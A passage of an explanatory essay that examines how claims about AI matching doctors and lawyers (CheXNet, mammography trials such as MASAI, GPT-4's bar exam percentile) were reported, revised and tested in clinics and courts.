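Stanford's news service chose the stronger wording two days later. Kubota (2017), in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, wrote that CheXNet had outperformed all four radiologists. That was a fair report of the version then public. Kubota also explained what it meant, namely that CheXNet agreed with a majority vote of radiologists more often than the individual radiologists did. Someone who read only the headline would have learned neither this nor that the contest involved four people and one type of image. Stanford's engineering school reran the text under a more careful headline, *Can an algorithm diagnose pneumonia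 better than a radiologist?*

The radiology news site AuntMinnie also used a question as its headline. Ridley's *Can AI diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists?* repeated the release's main claim but added the area under the curve and the phrase "matching or exceeding", which gave specialists some basis for judging the claim.

Ng made the boldest claim. On Twitter, the trade magazine Practical Patient Care recounts, he asked, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" and announced that "we can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists". MIT Technology Review then added "diagnosing dangerous lung diseases" to the list of things AI does better than humans. Within a few days, a result about one finding on 420 images had become a claim about lung disease and a question about radiologists' jobs. Radiologists replied to Ng that an X-ray is only one part of diagnosing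 pneumonia. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist who studies AI, thought the preprint was carefully worded to claim only detection on X-rays, and that Ng should have been as careful.

### What the revisions changed

The first version also had a technical flaw. The group had split the collection at random by image, but patients had between three and four X-rays each on average, so images of the same person could fall on both sides of the split. The network might then score well partly by recognising people's anatomy. A commenter raised this on Twitter almost at once. The group revised the split so that no patient appeared on both sides, and reported an area under the curve of 0.828, higher than before. The revised figure gives no support to some later accounts that treat CheXNet's result as a product of the leak.

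A version dated 25 December replaced the curve with F1 scores. Gichoya and Borstelmann said the earlier comparison had been unfair to the radiologists. Oakden-Rayner praised the team for discussing the flaw openly and correcting it. The Stanford ML Group explains on its project page that the new method used five sets of labels, four from the radiologists and one from CheXNet. The group calculated an F1 score for each set against each of the other four, then averaged the four scores.

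CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a lead the group reported as statistically significant. But one radiologist, identified by Gichoya and Borstelmann as the chest specialist, scored 0.442, so the statement that CheXNet had outperformed all four no longer held. On this measure, CheXNet was superhuman relative to the average of the four radiologists. The specialist's lead of 0.007 is too small to show that the specialist was better than CheXNet.

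All these scores are low. If two readers each flag 100 images, an F1 score of 0.435 means they have only 43 or 44 flagged images in common.

The averages also contain a less obvious result. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever of them supplies the ground truth. Taken literally, the project page means that each radiologist's average includes one comparison with CheXNet and three with colleagues. (Gichoya and Borstelmann describe comparisons with the three colleagues only.) If m is the average F1 score between two radiologists, then on the literal reading:

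0.387 = (0.435 + 3m) / 4, so m ≈ 0.371

The radiologists therefore agreed with CheXNet somewhat more than they agreed with one another. A likely reason is that CheXNet had learned from the reports of many radiologists, so its answers resembled a consensus. The result is respectable for a program built in about a month, but it measures only agreement between readers.

### The labels CheXNet learned from

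Critics also attacked the NIH's training labels. Radiologists write reports for other doctors and may leave out what both already know. A report on an intensive care patient might read "stable lines and tubes", for example, and software could take this to mean that the X-ray shows no disease. Several of the labels overlap. Radiologists use "infiltration", "consolidation" and "pneumonia" for appearances that are hard to tell apart, so they may give the same patch different labels.

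Oakden-Rayner checked samples of the images by eye for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). About 60% of the pneumonia labels were accurate under a lenient rule and 50% under a stricter clinical one. Both figures rest on one person's judgment, and they are higher than the 30 to 40% that Oakden-Rayner had estimated at the January 2018 discussion. When radiologists relabelled NIH images for other datasets, they also found little agreement with the original pneumonia labels, with an F1 score as low as 0.10. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* also reports problems with the labels' accuracy and clinical meaning.

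Rajpurkar replied in Practical Patient Care that the Stanford radiologists had relabelled the 420 test images, so mistakes in the training labels could not have inflated CheXNet's test score. This is right for the comparison with radiologists, because a network can learn a useful pattern from noisy examples, and a sound test would show whether it had. The reply doesn't cover the preprint's other main result, that CheXNet beat all earlier programs on all 14 findings. The group scored that comparison against the NIH's labels, so it partly measured how well each program predicted the output of the labelling software.

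A network can also learn to match the labels without learning to detect the disease. Most of the images labelled "pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) show a patient who already has a chest tube to drain the air. A network can classify these images correctly by detecting the tube, but that doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet.

### A better test, on 14 findings

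A year later the same group ran a stronger comparison. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) tested a successor, CheXNeXt, against nine radiologists from three institutions, six fully qualified and three still in training. The radiologists being tested no longer supplied the reference labels, which were set by majority vote of three other radiologists, all chest specialists. The test again used 420 images without patient histories.

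CheXNeXt had a significantly higher area under the curve than the radiologists on one finding, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and a significantly lower one on three: an enlarged heart, emphysema and hiatal hernia. The differences on the other ten, including pneumonia, were not statistically significant. For pneumonia, CheXNeXt scored 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823, but the interval around the difference ran from −0.087 to 0.125, so the data were compatible with either being clearly better.

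The group's summary, radiologist-level performance on 11 of 14 findings, is a little generous. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two readers are equally good, especially with 420 images. On fibrosis, or scarring of the lung, CheXNeXt scored 0.806 against the radiologists' 0.897, which still counted as no difference. The comparison also depended on the measure used. CheXNeXt's yes-or-no answers matched the specialists' 83% of the time across all findings, compared with 68% for the qualified radiologists. It also finished in a minute and a half, while the radiologists took four hours on average.

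Some of CheXNeXt's apparent lead came from a difference in labeling. It detected 75% of masses and the qualified radiologists detected 50%, but the radiologists had often seen the mass and called it a nodule, which is a smaller growth. When the group merged the two labels, CheXNeXt detected 72% and the radiologists 67%. In one of the group's example images, CheXNeXt correctly reported a pneumothorax, but its heat map, which marks the areas that most influenced the answer, highlighted the chest tube.

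By the end of 2018, the Stanford group was claiming performance "comparable to practicing radiologists" on images from one institution, and calling for tests in clinics. But the claim of November 2017 continued to circulate. Deena Mousa repeats it in the first sentence of *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a sceptical article from 2025, writing that CheXNet detected pneumonia "with greater accuracy than a panel of board-certified radiologists". The article argues that benchmark scores overstate what such software does in hospitals and that demand for radiologists is still growing.

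If "panel" just means four people, the sentence describes the first version of the preprint, which the group replaced within six weeks. If it means radiologists deciding together, CheXNet was never compared with one. The first version used a panel's majority vote as the ground truth, so no reader could outscore the panel. The error does little harm to Mousa's argument, which is about the gap between performance on tests and in hospitals. But it shows that an outdated claim can survive in the work of someone who isn't trying to promote the software, perhaps because a strong benchmark result makes the contrast with hospitals more striking.

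### Eighty-one studies

CheXNet was unusual mainly in the attention it received. For *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2020), Nagendran, Chen and colleagues searched the medical literature from 2010 to June 2019 for peer-reviewed studies comparing deep learning programs with doctors on medical images. They found 81 studies without random assignment. CheXNet did not qualify because it was a preprint, but its 2018 follow-up is among the 81.

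Only nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning the researchers set up the test before collecting the cases. The rest used existing images, as Stanford had. Just six studies tested the program in a real clinical setting. The median study compared the program with four experts, the same number as CheXNet's. In the median test set with a yes-or-no outcome, 44% of cases had the condition, far more than a screening clinic would see. A test like that makes it easy to miss false alarms that would overwhelm such a clinic, like those in the last row of the table above.

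Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the studies' researchers analysed their data. Common problems included small samples and patients left out of the analysis. A high-risk rating doesn't mean a result is wrong. Rating a study involves some judgement, and the reviewers acknowledge that the checklist they used was designed for older kinds of prediction model.

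The abstracts were more confident than these designs justified. In 61 of the 81, the researchers described the program as at least comparable to doctors, and in 23 of those they called it superior. None of the 23 mentioned a need for further prospective trials. This kind of inflation starts in the scientific paper, before any press officer or journalist reports the result.

Nagendran and colleagues also found two published randomised trials, both in China. One tested a program for diagnosing cataracts in children on 350 patients. It was correct 87% of the time, compared with 99% for senior consultants, although it had reached 98% in an earlier test without random assignment. The other trial tested a program designed to assist doctors, not replace them, by sounding an alert when it detects a polyp during a colonoscopy. Doctors using it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in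 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it.

Trials have become much more common since. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, counted 86 published between 2018 and late 2023, across all of medicine, not only imaging. The senior author was Rajpurkar, who also worked on CheXNet. Most of the trials reported a benefit on their main measure, but 54 of the 86 took place at a single centre. Citing Nagendran and colleagues' two trials as the current evidence would now understate how much there is.

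### Breast screening and the missing code

In January 2020 a Google team (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues) published a much stronger comparison than CheXNet's. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* tested a program on mammograms (breast X-rays) from about 26,000 women in the UK and 3,000 in the US. The team used biopsy-confirmed cancer in the following two to three years as ground truth, rather than other radiologists' opinions. They compared the program's results with the decisions radiologists had originally made in ordinary practice, with access to the patient's history and earlier scans.

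Compared with the US radiologists, the program reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4 points. In the UK the reductions were 1.2 and 2.7 points, measured against the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram there. Against the joint decision that the UK system produces, the team showed only that the program was not meaningfully worse. The paper's claim that the program could surpass human experts therefore holds for comparisons with single readers on stored images, but not for the British procedure as a whole.

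The main published objection was that other researchers could not check the result. In October 2020, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains and colleagues pointed out that the Google team had released neither its code nor enough detail about training for others to rebuild the networks. The team replied that the code depended on Google's internal systems and that it had no right to share the hospitals' images, although researchers could apply for access to the UK set. It also published an addendum with more training details.

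Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected that nobody could rerun the study, which leaves its result unconfirmed but is not evidence that it was false. Limited sharing of data and code was also normal in the field. Data were unavailable for 95% of the 81 studies Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, and code was unavailable for 93%. Even without the code or training details, a hospital can check such a claim by testing the finished program on its own patients.

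## What happened when image-reading systems reached hospitals?

A program can do well on X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training images and much worse on X-rays from another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested for this problem by rebuilding CheXNet, the Stanford program. They trained one version on images from the NIH, one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. They then tested each version on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training images (an internal test) and on patients from other hospitals, including a group in Indiana (an external test). The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

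| Trained on | Internal test | External tests |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Three of the five external scores were significantly lower than the internal ones. The other two were both Indiana tests, and only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

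The biggest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, occurred because the higher score partly reflected the program's ability to recognise which hospital an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from one place, and the same program scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as it had at the original hospitals.

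Zech and colleagues confirmed that a network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from. The one they trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the source. Another network could always tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

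They also tested the shortcut by building training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. With an even split, the program scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it was worse at detecting pneumonia, scoring 0.641 in Indiana, even though its internal score rose to 0.899.

The errors would have made the software hard to use in a clinic. When the researchers set the program trained on images from both hospitals to catch at least 95% of cases, it flagged 38 of the 39 Indiana patients with pneumonia and about 2,900 of the 3,768 without it. This was a research program, not a commercial product, and the three sources labelled their images differently, so we can't infer from the study how well other software will perform at new hospitals. But a program can score well at its developer's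 own hospitals and poorly elsewhere.

### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Some problems in clinics have little to do with whether a program recognises disease. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes Thai clinics where nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images in batches to a specialist, who usually replied in one to two weeks. Google had built a system that could grade a photograph while the patient waited. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Google's researchers visited these clinics over eight months, according to the company's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

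The system refused to grade images below a certain quality, because it had been trained on good images and guessing about poor ones could be dangerous. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (Heaven, 2020), in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system refused more than a fifth of all images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, and at one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

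An accuracy figure that covers only gradable images leaves out patients whose images the system rejects. If a system refuses 20% of images and is right about 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for 72 of every 100 patients. That figure is more useful to a clinic manager than the 90%.

The 2020 fieldwork showed that the system was hard to use in busy clinics, but its refusals were not diagnostic errors, and later evidence on its accuracy is good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) followed the system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme and reported a specificity of about 95%, almost identical to that of retina specialists. The study excluded people whose eyes could not both be photographed, so it provides less evidence about unusable images. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the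 study, accepted that the system was robust and considered the study's findings on feasibility and the delivery of care more valuable.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on deployed systems comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, so the software never replaced radiologists entirely.

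*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer rate is a much better measure than the majority vote used for CheXNet, because a cancer that turns up later counts against the screening procedure whatever the radiologists thought at the time. The workload figures in the table come from an earlier paper on the trial by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues.

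| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one, within a margin chosen in advance, rather than whether it is better. This makes sense when the new procedure has some other advantage, such as needing fewer radiologists. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.55 to 1.76 had to lie below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI procedure passed narrowly.

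The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so MASAI did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A rough check supports this conclusion, since chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √(82 + 93), or 13, between two counts of this size, and the actual gap was 11.

### How non-inferiority became a 12% reduction

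Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" and gave both counts, which correctly describes the two groups of women. But it had "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline and gave no confidence interval, and "non-inferiority" appeared only in the paper's full title at the end. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* then presented the difference as an effect of the software. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also reported a 12% reduction without the confidence interval, and quoted a breast radiologist who called the reduction clinically relevant.

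Two other articles reported the result correctly. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) did so in its headline, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* did so in its first sentence. Their medical readership doesn't by itself explain the difference, because AusDoc also writes mainly for medical readers.

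The release's other percentages are even less certain. The most striking is a 27% drop in aggressive subtypes, based on 43 cancers in one group and 59 in the other. By the same rough check, chance would typically produce a gap of about 10, so a gap of 16 is too small to rule out chance. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, but their conclusion lists "fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics" among the benefits.

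The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The missed cases here are the interval cancers, which appeared after screening. The AI group had 82 of them, or 19.5% of all its known cancers, so its total was about 420 and screening found about 338. The same calculation for the other group gives a total of about 355, of which screening found about 262. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly alike, so many of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Finding those early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up can't show which.

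MASAI's results are still valuable for a health service short of breast radiologists. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, with no increase in false alarms and good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers. Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening. The main doubts are about whether the results would hold in other settings, because the trial took place in one country, with one AI product, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

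### Reading scans without a doctor

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish trial in which software classified the mammograms of 31,301 women by risk. Under the AI procedure, mammograms rated low-risk, which were the majority, counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every mammogram also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two procedures on the same women, and nobody's care depended on the software alone.

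The AI procedure cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, by 14.8%, and failed the non-inferiority test for recall. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but wrongly writes that the increase achieved non-inferiority. For every 1,000 women, the AI procedure found one more cancer and called back about seven more women. The increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same while the workload fell by a similar amount.

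Regulators have started to allow this kind of use. On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports some screening mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must still read every mammogram the software does not classify as clearly normal (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). A monitoring system tracks each site's results and returns the site to full human reading if its results drift outside set limits.

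Vara's best-known evidence is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026), AI-supported screening in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 under standard double reading, with slightly fewer recalls. But Constantin points out that PRAIM tested a different mode, in which radiologists worked with the software. The study is good evidence that the software helps radiologists, but only indirect evidence that it can safely work without them. Vara says screening programmes will not adopt the new mode straight away, and hopes the certificate will make larger studies possible.

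Vara also notes that an autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, IDx-DR, came years earlier. The United States is moving more slowly on chest X-rays. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that Aidoc is developing software to draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The "nod" is a designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that gives a promising device closer attention during review but does not permit its sale.

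### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He based this advice about a job on a forecast about one skill, reading images. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hinton's 2016 advice was bad, because a student who took it would have missed a very good job market. Deena Mousa's 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty in the country, with average pay of about $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The shortage has continued into 2026. Lund University describes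 breast radiologists as in short supply, and Vara presents its software as a response to that shortage.

Hinton's forecast about image-reading skill held up better than his advice to stop training radiologists. He told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. His account is partly generous hindsight, since advice to stop training people is plainly about more than image analysis. Still, the ten years in his forecast are now up, and in breast screening one radiologist with software can do about as well as two without it. There is no comparable evidence for the full range of scans a radiologist reads.

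### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Mousa's article offers several reasons, not all of which count against the software. One that does is that the software reads scans less accurately outside the test, and Zech and colleagues provide the clearest example. The software can also lose its lead over radiologists without getting any worse. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies in which AI beat radiologists who were reading ordinary digital mammograms for an experiment, with an area under the curve of 0.87 against 0.81. When AI was compared with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening, the two performed similarly. Perhaps radiologists read more carefully when a patient's care depends on it.

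The second reason is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, and teaching. Software that read every image perfectly would therefore free up about a third of a radiologist's day. This undermines the claim that AI can do the job, even if it reads images perfectly. No mammography trial addresses whether AI could take over the other tasks too.

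Detection tools can even slow radiologists down, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), because someone has to sort the true findings from the false ones. The UK study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* used AI in a way that added readings. When the usual readers had cleared a mammogram but the software flagged it, two or three senior readers looked at it again. MASAI saved labour because it dropped the second reader for most women. The same software could therefore save time or add work, depending on what each hospital lets it replace.

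Law and payment are the third obstacle. The FDA had cleared more than 700 radiology programs by the time Mousa wrote, but nearly all of them assist a doctor who remains responsible. Mousa also describes malpractice insurance that covers only readings a physician has reviewed. Vara says that before it received its certificate in October 2025, no product on the market was authorised to act as an independent second reader of mammograms. Until then, even a program as good as any radiologist could not have replaced the second radiologist. These rules are mostly not evidence about capability, although regulators may withhold approval because nobody has yet shown that a product is safe.

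Rising demand has the least to do with capability. Older populations need more scans, and European screening programmes are extending the ages they cover. Cheaper reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Mousa cites as a precedent the switch from film to digital images in the 2000s, when radiologists read scans faster and the number of scans also grew. If AI has the same effect, hospitals could employ more radiologists because the software works. So although full employment among radiologists is good evidence against Hinton's advice, we can't infer much from it about how well AI reads scans.

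## What do bar and medical exam scores say about legal and medical work?

When states license people who pass bar and medical exams, they rely on much that the exams don't test. Someone who can answer 200 questions about contracts and evidence has almost always spent three years at law school, and can probably also interview a client and notice that a document is missing. A language model that gives the same answers may not have those abilities, so its score alone doesn't show that it can do the job. Researchers have to establish again, for models, that the exam measures professional ability (its construct validity).

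### GPT-4 and the top 10%

Most US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which lasts 12 hours and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and 30% from six essay questions. The other 20% come from two performance tests, in which candidates use supplied materials to draft a document such as a legal memo. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273.

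Katz, Bommarito and colleagues gave this exam to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a student average of 68%, and scored 297 overall. OpenAI checked its training data for the questions and reported that it did not find them, so contamination is unlikely to explain the score.

The team's March 2023 draft concentrated on the score. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) notes that the percentile appeared only in a footnote, which said GPT-4's score was approaching the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, put the figure in its first paragraph on 14 March, saying that GPT-4 had scored "around the top 10% of test takers". The same paragraph calls GPT-4 "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

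Fortune (2023) repeated the top 10% figure that day and attributed it to OpenAI. The American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, put the percentile in a headline, *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Forbes wrote that GPT-4 "beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar", although people trying to pass the bar aren't yet lawyers.

Katz's university, Illinois Tech, made the strongest claim. Its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), issued the day after GPT-4's launch, described the result as "proving" that AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". It also gave the 90th percentile as the rank for GPT-4's 75% on the multiple-choice questions, whereas the draft had calculated that percentile from the combined score. Katz himself told Wilkins, in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*,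 that the exam itself hardly mattered to him, and added that the result showed a model doing some of lawyers' tasks marginally better.

### One score, several percentiles

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't publish percentiles for it, so others have to estimate them. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for GPT-4's reported percentile in OpenAI's technical report, but could roughly reproduce it from a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, an older state exam with similar content and scoring.

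Most new law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The pass rate there in February 2023 was 43%, compared with 68% in July. A score at the 90th percentile in February therefore falls at a much lower percentile in July.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
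|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

No chart exists for first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. The average first-time score is about 287.6. The spread comes from the share of first-time candidates in New York who score below the pass mark:

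standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the pass mark and the average on a bell curve with that failure rate. The published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. Martínez uses a score of 298 for GPT-4, one point above the final paper's 297. A score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

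For candidates who passed, Martínez gives two figures. The abstract says about the 48th percentile, while the main table says the 45th. The lower figure fits the rest of the analysis better. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing them leaves 69% of the group, of whom GPT-4 beat the part between 31% and 62%:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 0.45

The 48th percentile matches a score of 300 in Martínez's conversion table, so the abstract may be based on a rounded score. Either way, GPT-4 scored slightly below the median person who passed. These estimates could be off by several points because they depend on the assumed bell curve and one state's pass rate.

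The row for first-time candidates suits a comparison with aspiring lawyers, and the row for those who passed suits a comparison with qualified lawyers. It's hard to think of a claim for which the February group would be the natural choice.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the critique. They told Reuters that the 90th percentile was a conservative estimate, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Using pre-pandemic results could change the estimate somewhat, but neither reason addresses Martínez's main objection, that most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it.

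### How reliable was the score itself?

Martínez also retested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice section, where it averaged 75.6% across 50 runs, almost exactly the original result. But the score depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when it was simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores correspond to about the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

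The essay scores are less certain. Official graders follow a detailed scoring guide for each question and first train on 30 sample essays until their marks agree. In the original study, two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, decided the marks together. They knew which answers came from GPT-4 and compared them with answers that Maryland had published as good examples, whose own marks are unknown. They also gave GPT-4 each part of a question separately, which human candidates don't get.

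Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce official grading. They say they marked conservatively and that outside lawyers who read samples gave marks at least as high. But small grading errors can shift a percentile substantially because many candidates score close to the average. According to Martínez, taking nine points off GPT-4's essay score of 140 would move it from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th on that half of the exam.

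The conclusion that GPT-4 passed is much safer. It scored about 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the pass would be wrong only if the graders had overrated its essays by about a fifth. "GPT-4 passed the bar exam" was therefore a sound claim about a task in 2023, but "top 10%" was misleading without the comparison group.

Later models have done better on legal essays. In 2023, law professors at the University of Maryland gave GPT-4 grades between C− and B on their final exams. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 received an A+ on three of eight exams there and nothing below a B. Citing GPT-4's 15th percentile as the level of current models would now understate their performance.

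### From the exam to legal work

A model that writes good exam essays may still be unable to do legal work. Martínez points out that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that legal practice doesn't involve answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less than it would on a university admissions test.

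The performance tests come closest to legal practice. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with them, because candidates must rely only on the supplied materials and not on what they know of real law. GPT-4 scored 4.2 out of 6, the same as on the essays. But a practising lawyer usually has to find the relevant cases, which the tests supply.

Language models have caused trouble at this stage. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. They had filed it on 1 March, two weeks before GPT-4's release, so the case is not evidence about GPT-4. But GPT-4 could also invent sources. Katz and colleagues warned of this in their paper and recommended that people check its work.

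By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions from several countries about filings that contained invented material. Each case also involved a person who failed to check the filing. The database can't show how often models invent citations, because nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that contain no errors.

Controlled tests give a better idea of the error rate. In 2024 a group from Stanford and Yale led by Varun Magesh tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. These products search a database of real legal documents and give the results to a language model, which is meant to prevent invented citations. The group counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the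 questions, and GPT-4 without a legal database did so on 43%. Some questions deliberately contained a false premise, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. An answer that cites a real case can still be wrong, because the model can cite the case for something the court never said.

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that three legal research products and ChatGPT had scored between 74% and 78% on about 200 legal research questions, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. These results suggest that AI is competitive with practising lawyers at answering research questions, an important legal task that is much closer to the job than a bar exam is.

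*Large language models in cryptocurrency securities cases* notes that research on language models in law had mostly tested them on exams, and instead tests GPT-3.5 on tasks based on real cases. GPT-3.5 was poor at identifying which laws the facts might have violated. It did better at drafting, and mock jurors reached similar decisions whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written the complaint.

In a randomised trial published in 2025, 127 law students completed six realistic assignments with OpenAI's o1-preview, with an AI product that searches legal sources, or without AI. Both tools made the students considerably faster and improved the quality of their work on most assignments. Students using o1-preview also submitted more invented material than those without AI, while students using the search product submitted about as much. Because the trial used students and exercises, it doesn't show what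 happens to clients, but it gives much better grounds than bar exam scores for expecting these tools to help lawyers.

### Near-perfect medical exams and the Oxford study

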